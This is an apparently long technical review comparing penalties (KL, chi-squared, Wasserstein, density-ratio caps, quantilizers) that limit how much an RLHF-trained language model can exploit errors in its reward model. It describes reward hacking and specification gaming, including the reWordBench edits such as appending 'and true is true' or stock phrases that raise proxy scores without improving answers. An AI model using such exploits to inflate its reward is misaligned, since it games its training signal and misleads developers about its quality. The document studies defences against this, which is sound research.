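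### Rare and unseen responses

The formula contains no density ratio, so C can matter even when the reference policy never gives it. If C's reference probability falls from 0.1 to zero and B's rises to 0.4, then at λ = 0.6 the amount by which Φ(e) exceeds the mean error increases from 0.12 to 0.16, because more probability is now close enough to C to be worth moving there. Giving C would then incur an infinite penalty under KL or chi-squared, whereas the Wasserstein penalty for moving probability p to C is λ · p times the distance.

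If the error is within the slope limit, the best penalised policy loses at most 2λ · W(π\*, π₀) of true reward relative to any comparator π\*. This guarantee, unlike the chi-squared one, is just as good for a rare response as for a common one at the same distance, so it helps when good responses are rare.

A Wasserstein penalty also helps with heavy tails. One example is the earlier error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which no KL penalty tolerates. Suppose that the distance between two responses equals the difference between their errors. The exploit that raised the mean error from 1.5 to about 16.5 then had to move probability a total distance of about 15, so at λ = 1 it gains nothing after the penalty. The error's variance can even be infinite, as long as its mean is finite. But the penalty can't tolerate an error that grows faster than in proportion to distance. If distances have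 no upper limit, Φ(e) is then infinite for every λ.

However, the guarantee for unseen responses depends entirely on the assumption about slope. Comparisons between reference responses can show that the average squared error on those responses is small, but the slope condition must hold for every pair of responses, including pairs that no rater has seen. A finite sample can therefore refute the condition but not confirm it.

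### Small edits that fool the reward model

Suppose that adding a stock phrase to any answer raises its proxy reward by one point without improving the answer, and moves the answer a distance of only 0.05. Under a Wasserstein penalty with λ = 2, adding the phrase to every answer gains one point and incurs a penalty of 0.1. Removing the incentive requires a λ of 20, but then moving to a better answer at distance 1 is worthwhile only if that answer scores more than 20 points higher. Under a KL penalty, always adding a phrase that the reference policy adds once in a million answers incurs a penalty of about 13.8β, however short the phrase is.

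Kuhn and colleagues describe a related hard limit, under which no probability can move farther than a distance r. The worst case is then the largest error within r of each response, averaged over the reference distribution. Adversarial training uses the same quantity for image classifiers, which tiny changes to an image can fool.

Reward models for text have the same weakness. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from a standard test of reward models and altered them in 28 ways meant to preserve the meaning or at least the ranking, such as putting quotation marks around the text, adding spaces around punctuation, or appending "and true is true" five times. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, and some did worse than chance on some alterations. One model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from over 95% to 73% when the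 right and wrong solutions swapped answer formats. If an edit leaves the true reward unchanged, any change in the score is a change in the error. The team didn't tailor the edits to particular models, and they expect that tailored ones would do more damage.

High accuracy doesn't rule out steep errors either. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) considers true rewards that come in whole-number levels and a reward model whose scores have noise of less than half a level. Such a model always ranks a better response above a worse one, but it can score two equally good responses almost a full level apart, even when their texts are nearly identical.

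One remedy is to flatten the reward model. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained one to give similar scores to paraphrases. On hard chat examples, this cut the accuracy lost to alterations from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy on the unaltered examples fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. For image generators, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise treats reward hacking as the exploitation of directions in which the reward model's score rises sharply.

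But a flat reward model isn't enough to meet the condition, which applies to the model's error. If a small edit makes a correct answer false, the true reward drops sharply, so a reward model that gives both versions the same score has an error that changes just as sharply.

### What counts as close

The choice of distance therefore determines which errors a given λ covers. Sometimes there is a natural choice. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* compares a washed-out photograph with two candidates for the original, the correct image and one that is far too dark. The correct image's grey-level histogram has a KL divergence of 5.05 from the photograph's, and the dark image's has 2.33, so the dark image is closer by KL. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, so the correct image is closer by that measure, because a difference in grey level roughly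 matches a difference that people can see.

Text has no such scale. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tests nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. In one example, the original sentence is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly equivalent to it, while adding "not" after "may" reverses its meaning. The table compares three ways of measuring how far the paraphrase and the negation are from the original. For sentence embeddings, it uses the straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to length 1, calculated from the similarity scores of one of the models, gte-base.

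| Distance | To the opposite | To the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 1 | 3 |
| Token embeddings, after matching up the words | one added word | one added word and two substitutions |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Edit distance wrongly puts the opposite closer to the original than the paraphrase is. Token embeddings shorten the distance between "help" and "boost" because the words are related, but the opposite still matches the original in every word except "not". Eight of the nine sentence embedding models also put the opposite closer, and the ninth put the two at equal distance, although sentence embeddings are supposed to fix this problem.

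This example is worse than typical. The embeddings placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time for pairs people rated as very similar, and about 48% of the time for pairs rated roughly similar. But the absolute distance matters more here than the ranking. If the opposite answer deserves 3 points less and the reward model misses the difference, the error rises by 3 over a distance of 0.35, and λ would have to be about 8.7 to offset this. Embedding models and reward models both usually start from language models, so they may well overlook the same details.

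Training can make embeddings more sensitive to negation, but each such fix covers only the differences that somebody thought of. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, fine-tuned a sentence-embedding model on negated and paraphrased pairs. On a test of translation errors, the model's sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, compared with about 1 for an unrelated sentence. Its sensitivity to a changed number rose only from 0.01 to 0.02, and it got worse at retrieving documents.

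Another option is to measure distance inside the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises drift in a compressed internal representation trained to keep only what matters for preferences. This distance leaves out irrelevant rewording, but it also leaves out anything raters care about that the compression has discarded. At the other extreme, a designer can set the distance between any two different responses to 1, which gives the total variation distance, so it no longer matters how similar their wording is.

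### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a Wasserstein penalty on language models. Its motivating example is a picture of a small cat. If the reference policy would output "cat", switching to "kitten" is a smaller change in meaning than switching to "table", but f-divergences can't distinguish the two changes.

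At each position in a response, the method computes the Wasserstein distance between the trained and reference policies' next-token distributions, given the same preceding text. The penalty is the sum of these distances over all positions. The distance between two tokens is the straight-line distance between their embeddings in the reference model, which stay fixed during training.

Finding the cheapest plan exactly is too slow for a large vocabulary, so Na and colleagues use the Sinkhorn distance, which adds a term that favours spread-out plans. If P_ij is the probability moved between tokens i and j, it is the smallest value of

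Σ P_ij · d_ij + (1/κ) · Σ P_ij · (log P_ij − 1)

where κ is 100 in the main experiments. A larger κ brings the result closer to the exact distance. The dual problem is to choose numbers φ_i and ψ_j that maximise

Σ φ_i · π_i + Σ ψ_j · π₀_j − (1/κ) · Σ exp(κ(φ_i + ψ_j − d_ij))

The exact distance has a strict rule that φ_i + ψ_j can't exceed d_ij, and the exponential softens it. In the conjugate, this turns the largest value over destinations into a smoothed maximum. The best plan has the form u_i · exp(−κ · d_ij) · v_j, and the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds u and v by alternately rescaling the rows and columns until they match the two policies. Then φ_i = (log u_i)/κ. (The paper prints a minus sign here, which contradicts its own derivation.)

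Training subtracts β · φ_i from the reward whenever the policy writes token i, where β corresponds to λ. Na and colleagues treat the rest of the dual as a constant. This gives the right gradient for the choice of the next token, but the rest of the dual depends on earlier tokens, so the training signal leaves out part of each token's effect on later penalties.

Two shortcuts reduce the computation. Each token can exchange probability only with its 512 nearest neighbours, and the algorithm lumps together all tokens outside each policy's 128 most likely. Training took 2.5% longer than with KL and used about 79 gigabytes of memory instead of 64.

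In the main experiments, the team trained Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. The baselines were the usual KL penalty and five other f-divergences, including forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the KL formula. For each method, the team tried eight penalty strengths and reported the best model. GPT-4o compared responses to 50 prompts five times. The table gives win rates against the reference policy and against the KL-trained policy.

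| Penalty | Summaries, against reference | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against reference | Dialogue, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 84.8% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6% | 4.0% | 80.8% | 56.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.0% | 20.4% | 74.4% | 42.4% |
| Alpha divergence (0.5) | 72.4% | 30.4% | 79.2% | 52.4% |
| Total variation | 36.4% | 5.2% | 74.8% | 37.6% |
| Chi-squared | 90.4% | 54.0% | 79.6% | 34.4% |
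| Wasserstein | 92.4% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 61.6% |

The Wasserstein penalty came first in every column, but its lead over chi-squared when summaries were compared with the reference was within the margin of error. With the larger Gemma-7B, its win rate against KL on summaries was only 53.2%. The margins of error account for the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses, but not for differences between training runs.

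The ablations also make it hard to attribute the gains over KL to the geometry alone. Replacing straight-line distance with cosine distance raised the win rate against KL on summaries from 60.8% to 64.4%. Running the Sinkhorn algorithm for 30 steps instead of 10, which should make the distance more accurate, lowered it to 53.6%. The Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.917 across training, so they mostly penalised the same changes.

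None of this directly tests protection against reward errors, since the team didn't compare proxy reward with a gold reward as training went on. On programming problems, where the reward came from running the code against tests, the method solved 8.79%, compared with 8.32% for KL. That experiment used no learned reward model, so if the small gain is real, it probably came from easier optimisation.

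### From tokens to whole responses

A KL penalty is the same whether it is applied to tokens or to whole responses, because the divergences at each position add up to the divergence between complete responses. Wasserstein distances don't add up this way, so a token-level Wasserstein penalty tolerates its own set of reward errors, which follows from a standard identity in reinforcement learning.

Let Q be the average error of the finished response if the policy writes a given next token and the reference policy writes the rest. The trained policy's average error exceeds the reference's by the amount its next-token choices raise Q, summed over positions and averaged over the texts it produces. If Q changes by at most λ per unit of embedding distance between tokens, then by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, applied at each position, the total rise in error is at most λ times the sum of the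 exact token-level Wasserstein distances.

The method uses the same slope condition as the sequence-level theory, but applies it to single tokens. After "Polar bear DNA may", writing "not" instead of "help" can change Q by the full value of a correct answer, but the penalty depends only on the distance between those two tokens. Both policies then continue from the text containing "not", so the trained policy incurs no further penalty if it finishes the sentence as the reference would. A paraphrase that begins with a different word may incur a larger penalty even though its meaning is the same.

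The 512-neighbour limit also departs from the theory. It treats tokens outside this limit as infinitely far away, so the penalty for moving probability to a token with no likely neighbours under the reference policy would be infinite without the small constants that the code adds for numerical stability. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) applies the same duality to a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of gaps between preferred and rejected responses, so its guarantees concern uncertain preferences, not the policy's movement.

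## How do the penalties compare on the same reward error?

Suppose that the reference policy gives one particular response once in a million times. The reward model overrates this response by E points and scores all the others correctly. The conjugate Φ(e), which is the amount the error takes off the guaranteed true reward, follows from the formulas already derived. With p for the response's reference probability and d for its distance from every other response,

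KL: Φ(e) = β · log(1 − p + p · exp(E/β))

chi-squared: Φ(e) = pE + p(1 − p)E²/(4β)

Wasserstein: Φ(e) = pE + (1 − p) · max(0, E − λd)

The table uses β = 1 for KL and chi-squared, and λ = 5 and d = 1 for Wasserstein.

| E | KL | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00005 | 0.000008 | 0.000004 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.000035 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6.19 | 0.00012 | 15.0 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 0.25 | 995 |

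Under a KL penalty, a reward error of size E causes almost no loss when E is well below β · log(1/p), which is 13.8 here. Well above that threshold, each extra point of error adds almost a full point of loss. The policy that exploits the error most gives the response 2.2% of the time at E = 10 and 99.8% of the time at E = 20.

Under chi-squared, the corresponding policy at E = 20 gives the response only 11 times in a million, and Φ(e) doesn't reach 1 until E is about 2,000. Rarity also increases the tolerated error much more than it does under KL. If the response were a thousand times rarer, the KL threshold would rise from 13.8 to 20.7, while the error at which Φ(e) reaches 1 under chi-squared would rise from 2,000 to about 63,000.

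The Wasserstein threshold is λd = 5, however rare the response is. Once E exceeds 5, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the overrated response.

### Matching the strength of the penalties

Equal β is not equal strength, because a chi-squared penalty with β = 1 also charges more than KL for useful changes. A fairer comparison sets the strengths so that some useful change costs the same under both. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good, and training raises their total probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The density ratios are 1.8 for the good half and 0.2 for the rest, so

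KL = 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2 ≈ 0.368

chi-squared = 0.5 · (1.8 − 1)² + 0.5 · (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

The two penalties are equal if β is 1 for KL and about 0.575 for chi-squared.

The result for rare errors still holds by a wide margin after this adjustment. With β = 0.575, the chi-squared value is 0.00005 at E = 10 and 0.00019 at E = 20. β would have to be about 36,000 times smaller than this for the chi-squared value to reach KL's 6.19 at E = 20.

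Raising β to about 5.6 would make the KL penalty protect as well as chi-squared at E = 20, but it would also limit ordinary improvement. If the good half of the responses scores 2 points above the rest, the best KL policy gives good responses 88% of the time at β = 1 but only 59% of the time at β = 5.6. The matched chi-squared policy gives them 93% of the time.

The choice between KL and chi-squared barely matters for errors that affect many responses. If the reward model overrates half of all responses by 2 points, Φ(e) is about 1.43 under both matched penalties. The policy that exploits this error most produces overrated responses 88% of the time under KL and 93% under chi-squared, both close to the 90% at which the two penalties are equal.

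Matching the Wasserstein penalty also requires assuming a distance between the good and bad halves. If that distance is 1, the penalty for the useful change is 0.4λ, so λ has to be 0.92. The rare response is then worth exploiting once E exceeds 0.92. A λ of 5 matches only if the two halves are about 0.18 apart. So at matched strength, the Wasserstein penalty protects well against the rare response only if that response is much farther from ordinary answers than the good ones are.

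### The cost of protection

Training uses only the proxy reward, so a penalty that suppresses an overrated rare response also suppresses an excellent one in the same way. Suppose the one-in-a-million response really is 20 points better than the others. The KL policy with β = 1 produces it 99.8% of the time, for a gain of almost 20 points. The matched chi-squared policy produces it about 18 times in a million, for a gain of 0.0004 points.

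A policy that always gives the response has a KL divergence of log(1/p), or 13.8, and a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1, or 999,999. Even multiplied by 0.575, the chi-squared penalty would outweigh any plausible score. The Wasserstein penalty with λ = 5 and d = 1 is only 5.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when developers know only the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that any method of choosing responses will, in some cases, fall short of a comparator with a coverage coefficient of at most C by at least √C/4 times the root mean square error. For a comparator that always gives a one-in-a-million response, C is a million and the shortfall can be 250 times the root mean square error. A chi-squared penalty therefore isn't needlessly restrictive when developers know only the mean squared error. Whether the restriction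 is worthwhile depends on how often very unusual responses deserve the very high scores they get, which no penalty on movement away from the reference policy can determine.

### What each penalty requires of the error

KL and chi-squared differ because their penalties rise at different rates as a response becomes more common. For an f-divergence, the rate is β times the slope of f at the density ratio L. If this rate increases slowly with L, the policy can still gain by exploiting large reward errors on rare responses, but a fast enough increase makes the penalty outweigh that gain.

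The table extends the comparison to three more penalties. The condition on the error gets weaker from top to bottom. An error with a limited range has a finite exponential moment, an error with a finite exponential moment and a limited downside has a finite variance, and so on.

| Penalty | Rate at which it rises with L | What must be limited in the error | Divergence from always giving the one-in-a-million response |
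|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | constant once L exceeds 1 | range | 1 |
| KL | log L | exponential moment | 13.8 |
| Power of order a, between 1 and 2 | L to the power a − 1 | moment of order a/(a − 1) | 1,332 for a = 1.5 |
| Chi-squared | L | variance | 999,999 |
| Cap on L at 1/q | zero up to the cap, then infinite | mean absolute error | infinite unless 1/q is at least a million |

Wasserstein distance has no place in this order, because it limits the slope of the error and ignores rarity.

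These pairings come from the divergences themselves, not from the choice of proof. In *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, Agrawal and Horel (2020) study how small an f-divergence between two distributions can be when the average of some function differs between them by a given amount. They prove that the best possible bound comes from a generalised version of the logarithm of the exponential moment, defined for each divergence. For KL, this is the ordinary logarithm of the exponential moment.

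KL and chi-squared are nearly the same close to the reference policy when their curvatures match, as their conjugates showed. In *Worst-case sensitivity*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020) calculate how fast the worst-case average cost over a set of distributions rises as the set begins to grow around an estimate. The rate is proportional to the cost's standard deviation for every smooth f-divergence, but it depends on the cost's range for total variation and on its steepest slope for Wasserstein distance.

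An approximation that assumes the policy moves only a little quickly fails for the rare response. For E = 10 and β = 1, using only the mean and variance of the error gives an estimate of 0.00006 for Φ(e) under KL. The true value is more than 350 times larger, because the policy that exploits the error makes the response over 20,000 times as common.

Gotoh and colleagues also warn that a decision that is robust to one set of distributions can be less robust to another set than a decision made with no protection. Developers who choose a penalty for mathematical convenience could run into the same problem.

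### Total variation

The total variation distance is half the average of |L − 1| under the reference policy, which equals the total probability that training has moved. Kuhn and colleagues show that it is also the largest difference that any function with values between 0 and 1 can have between its averages under the two distributions. Rescaling an error to that interval gives

E_π[e] − m ≤ (highest error − lowest error) · TV(π, π₀)

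where m is again the mean error under the reference policy. Since total variation is the Wasserstein distance with every pair of different responses at distance 1, the Wasserstein column in the first table holds for it too. A penalty of λ · TV offsets the error completely if the error's range is at most λ. Otherwise, the policy can profit by moving probability to the most overrated response.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that if losses have no upper limit, the worst-case average loss within any total variation distance above zero is infinite, so no condition weaker than a limited range can keep it finite. The proof uses a distribution that samples from the estimated distribution with probability 1 − ε and returns a single bad outcome with probability ε. Choosing worse and worse outcomes raises the average loss without limit, but the distance between the two distributions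 never exceeds ε.

For a language model, a limit of 0.01 on total variation allows the policy to replace one answer in a hundred with any text. If the reward overrates the one-in-a-million response by 1,000 points, switching those answers to it adds about 10 points to the average error. A response with zero reference probability could add about as much, a case that *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* calls "popping".

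### Powers of the density ratio

Between KL and chi-squared lies a family of divergences with

f(L) = (L^a − aL + a − 1) / (a(a − 1))

Statisticians call these penalties Cressie–Read divergences, and Brekelmans and colleagues study them as α-divergences. The order a can be any number above 1. As a approaches 1 the divergence becomes KL, and at a = 2 it is half the chi-squared divergence. They all have the same curvature at L = 1, so they are nearly equal for small movements without adjusting β.

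Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, supplies the matching moment. With b = a/(a − 1),

E_π[e] − m ≤ (E_π₀[|L − 1|^a])^(1/a) · (E_π₀[|e − m|^b])^(1/b)

For a = 2, b is also 2 and the bound uses the standard deviation. For a = 1.5, it uses the third moment, and for a = 1.25 the fifth. The conjugate depends on the same power:

f\*(t) = ((1 + (a − 1)t)^b − 1) / a

as long as the expression inside the inner bracket is positive. Unlike the exponential in KL's conjugate, this grows only like a power of t. An error whose probability of exceeding t falls like 1/t³ has finite moments of every order below 3, so any a above 1.5 tolerates it. If the probability falls like 1/t^1.5, a must be above 3.

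The next table uses the one-in-a-million response again, with β = 1. The "useful change" is still the rise in the good half's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and the last two columns give the penalties.

| Order a | Φ(e) at E = 10 | Φ(e) at E = 20 | Useful change | Always giving the rare response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.022 | 6.19 | 0.37 | 13.8 |
| 1.25 | 0.00042 | 0.0062 | 0.35 | 98 |
| 1.5 | 0.00014 | 0.00089 | 0.34 | 1,332 |
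| 2 (half chi-squared) | 0.00006 | 0.00022 | 0.32 | 500,000 |

Going from KL to order 1.25 cuts the loss from the 20-point error by a factor of nearly a thousand. The remaining loss is so small that going on to order 2 adds little benefit. Order 1.25 also keeps an excellent rare response much easier to reach, since a lead of about 100 points would justify moving to it, compared with half a million at order 2. However, its weaker protection fails at smaller errors. At E = 60, Φ(e) is 0.84 for order 1.25 and 0.002 for order 2.

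This makes an intermediate order attractive if the largest plausible error is a few tens of times β. Most results in the χPO experiment came from a penalty that grows like L^1.25, so the relevant property of the reward error there was closer to its fifth moment than to its variance.

### Caps on the density ratio

The last penalty in the comparison is a hard rule: no response may become more than 1/q times as common as it was under the reference policy. As an f-divergence, it has f(L) = 0 for L up to 1/q and infinity above, so there is no β to choose. The conjugate of this f is t/q for positive t and zero otherwise. Searching over η as before gives

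Φ(e) = the smallest value of η + E_π₀[max(e − η, 0)]/q over all η

This equals the average error among the most overrated fraction q of the reference policy's responses. Setting η = 0 shows that this average is at most E_π₀[|e|]/q, the mean absolute error divided by q.

With q = 0.1, the policy can raise the one-in-a-million response to at most one in 100,000. The average error from that response is at most 0.0001 at E = 10, 0.0002 at E = 20 and 0.01 at E = 1,000. This maximum grows in proportion to E, whereas the chi-squared value grows with E².

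If we maximize the proxy reward instead of the error, the best policy under the cap samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by proxy reward. It gives responses 1/q times their reference probability, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities sum to 1.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this sampling rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop and called an agent that follows it a quantilizer. She aimed to get useful work from a powerful AI system whose goals leave out things its operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. An agent that picks at random from the top 10% of such actions should do better than a typical human but is unlikely to choose a strategy that almost no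 human would try.

Taylor proved that if actions have some hidden harm that is never negative, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100. Here, the hidden harm is the reward error. The bound follows from the cap because no action becomes more than 1/q times as common, so no action's contribution to the average harm grows by more than that factor.

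Quantilizers are also optimal when the developers know only that the error is never negative and averages at most k under the reference policy. For any policy, the most harmful error is entirely on the response with the highest density ratio, and it makes the average true reward lower than the average proxy reward by k times that ratio. The guaranteed true reward is therefore the average proxy reward minus k times the highest density ratio. Among all policies with the same highest ratio, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward.

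For example, suppose proxy scores under the reference policy are evenly spread from 0 to 10, and k = 0.05. A 0.1-quantilizer has an average proxy reward of 9.5 and a guarantee of 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0, the highest possible. A 0.01-quantilizer has an average proxy reward of 9.95, but its guarantee is only 4.95, the same as the reference policy's.

The assumption that errors are never negative matters a great deal. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the guarantee to reward models that may underrate responses by up to c points. The possible loss becomes

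(k + (1 − q)c) / q

In the example, if the reward model can underrate some responses by one point, the possible loss rises from 0.5 to 9.5, which leaves no useful guarantee. Underrated responses can offset overrated ones in the average, so a small mean error no longer implies that large overratings are rare. If the developers instead know that the mean absolute error is at most 0.05, the loss stays below 0.5 whether the model overrates or underrates responses.

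Gotoh and colleagues find a similar dependence for caps just above 1, where the worst-case average rises in proportion to the gap between the mean and the minimum. A policy under such a cap can hardly raise the probability of overrated responses, but it can reduce the probability of the most underrated ones to zero.

Carey also shows when quantilizers stop being the best choice. If overratings have a known maximum but underratings have no limit, either full optimisation or imitation of the base distribution has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

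Carey's experiments used three games with misleading proxies. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive to a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. The quantilizers imitated the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In all three games, they earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. Those agents got high proxy scores but low true reward.

Plain imitation was harder to beat. The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat it in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong. Video Pinball was the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee. The experiment is a weak test of that theory because the game had just 380 demonstrations, which would have left a 0.01-quantilizer with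 about four to learn from.

Best-of-n sampling also caps each response's probability at n times its reference probability, because a response can win only if it is among the n draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows that the damage from reward errors can grow like √n times the root mean square error. Increasing n makes a good response more likely to appear among the draws, but it also loosens the cap. The paper's chi-squared sampler sets the penalty separately from the number of draws. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the chi-squared sampler kept its gains.

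MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the one-in-a-million response shows how caps can fail over several steps. Suppose the response consists of six choices, each with a probability of 0.1 under the reference policy, and the reward model ranks the overrated option first each time. A 0.1-quantilizer applied to each choice separately always takes that option, which raises the probability of the complete response from one in a million to 1. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the cap has to apply to whole responses.

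## What changes when the uncertainty is placed on the reward itself?

The penalties compared so far take the reward model's scores as given and limit how far the policy can move. Other researchers use DRO to let the adversary change the rewards, without limiting the policy, or to let it change the data from which a model learns people's preferences. The three approaches use much of the same mathematics and often share a name, but they protect against different failures.

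| What the adversary changes | What the developers supply | What the method hedges against |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, as in the conjugate Φ(e) | A reference policy and a divergence | Reward errors that a policy could exploit at a low penalty |
| The rewards of responses | A distribution or set of plausible rewards | Errors where the reward is known to be uncertain |
| The prompts, comparisons or labels in the training data | A distance between distributions of data | Users or prompts that differ from those in training |

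A stock phrase might raise any answer's proxy reward by a point without improving the answer. A KL penalty discourages the phrase if the reference policy rarely uses it. A set of plausible rewards helps if it includes a reward function that gives no credit for the phrase. Reweighting the training data doesn't help if raters liked the phrase on every kind of prompt. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists systematically wrong preference labels among the limitations of the data-based approach.

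### A distribution of rewards for each response

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami and colleagues replace a response's single score with a distribution p of the rewards it might deserve. This distribution could come from an ensemble, which is a group of separately trained reward models. An adversary can replace p with another distribution Q, but incurs a penalty of γ times the KL divergence between them. The robust reward is

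r̃(y) = the smallest value of E_Q[r] + γ · KL(Q, p) over all distributions Q

Apart from the sign, this is the problem that defined Φ(e) under a KL penalty, with −r in place of the error and p in place of the reference policy. The solution therefore has the same form:

r̃(y) = −γ · log E_p[exp(−r/γ)]

The adversary's best choice reweights each possible reward by exp(−r/γ), which makes low rewards more likely. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the robust reward is

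r̃(y) = μ − σ²/(2γ)

This resembles the earlier result for Gaussian errors, Φ(e) = m + s²/(2β), but there s² is the variance of the error across the reference policy's responses, a single number for the whole prompt. Here σ² measures the uncertainty about an individual response's reward, so the correction can change which response scores highest. With γ = 1, a response with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 has a robust reward of 1, which is below the 1.5 of a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.

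The policy can then train on r̃ with the usual KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues set γ equal to β for simplicity, although the two need not be equal. If they are, the best policy weights each response's reference probability by exp(μ/β − σ²/(2β²)). Halving β then doubles the mean-reward term in the exponent and quadruples the uncertainty term.

The central inequality shows when the correction is useful. Training on r̃ instead of the mean score changes the error on each response from e to e − σ²/(2γ). Suppose again that the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 20 points, which made Φ(e) 6.19 under KL with β = 1. If the standard deviation for that response is 4 points and γ = 1, the correction removes 8 points of the error, and Φ falls to 0.15. If the ensemble members all make the same mistake, as they may well do when trained on the same comparisons, the standard deviation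 is close to zero and Φ(e) hardly changes.

The same paper also uses a Bayesian argument to derive a formula with the opposite sign. It treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response counts as optimal and averages this probability over the possible rewards. In the Gaussian case this gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. A developer who trusted p and wanted the highest average reward would use neither correction, because the average depends only on μ. Subtracting the variance is a choice to be cautious about p rather than something p requires.

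### Mean, minimum and variance-penalised mean

Developers who train an ensemble usually combine its scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that all three come from the formula for r̃. When γ is very large, any change to p is too costly for the adversary, and r̃ is the mean. As γ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and r̃ becomes the minimum. Between these limits, the logarithm expands as

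r̃ = μ − σ²/(2γ) + κ₃/(6γ²) − …

where κ₃ is the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Stopping after the second term gives the variance-penalised mean, with 1/(2γ) as the multiple of the variance. For a Gaussian distribution, the later terms are all zero.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it 0. The mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64.

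| γ | Robust reward | Mean minus variance/(2γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

At γ = 1 the variance formula gives too high a reward, because it leaves out the later terms, through which the two low scores would lower the reward further. At γ = 0.1 it gives a reward below all ten scores, which no reweighting of those scores could produce.

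Small ensembles also make the variance hard to estimate. For Gaussian scores from K models, the relative error of the estimated variance is about √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five models and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 models. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles. The later terms are even harder to estimate, and applying the exact formula to a few sampled scores gives a robust reward that is too high on average. Hahami and colleagues also suggest a Bayesian final layer, which gives a Gaussian distribution of rewards from a single model. With either method, the variance is useful only if it is large where the reward model is wrong.

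### Sets of reward vectors

Wang and colleagues treat the proxy rewards for a prompt's n possible responses as a single vector. The adversary can choose any distribution of reward vectors within a Wasserstein distance δ of this one. This distance is between reward vectors, whereas the Wasserstein penalty on policies uses distances between responses. Average reward depends only on the mean of the adversary's distribution, so the adversary is in effect choosing one error vector of size at most δ.

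The way of measuring size determines the penalty, through what mathematicians call the dual norm:

- If the absolute errors can add up to at most δ, the adversary spends all of δ on the policy's most common response. The penalty is δ times that response's probability.
- If the limit is on the square root of the summed squares, the penalty is δ times the length of the vector of probabilities. Derman and colleagues' approach gave the same penalty.
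- If each error can be as large as δ, the adversary lowers every reward by δ. The penalty is the same for every policy, so the best choice is still to maximise the proxy reward.

Wang and colleagues use the first limit. Plain DRO then maximises

E_π[r̂] − δ · (highest probability of any response)

The penalty depends only on the probabilities, not on which responses they belong to. It is lowest for the uniform policy, which gives every possible response equally often. The best policy divides its probability equally among the k highest-scoring responses, where k maximises the average proxy reward of those responses minus δ/k. The proxy's ranking therefore affects which responses are included, but not their relative probabilities once included. In effect, the policy is a quantilizer whose reference policy is uniform.

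A uniform policy is a poor fallback for a language model, since almost every possible string of text is gibberish. Weighting the errors can restore the reference policy as the fallback. In a second version of their theory, Wang and colleagues limit the average absolute error under a distribution that represents the reward model's training data. The penalty is then that limit times the policy's highest density ratio relative to that distribution. Carey and Taylor's quantilizers cap the same ratio, so specifying a set of possible rewards and restricting the policy can describe the same method.

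### Regret instead of value

Plain DRO maximises the policy's worst-case average reward, or value. Wang and colleagues instead minimise its worst-case regret, the difference between the policy's value and the best policy's value under the same rewards. An error that lowers the reward of every available response lowers the policy's value but may cause no regret, because no other choice would have done better.

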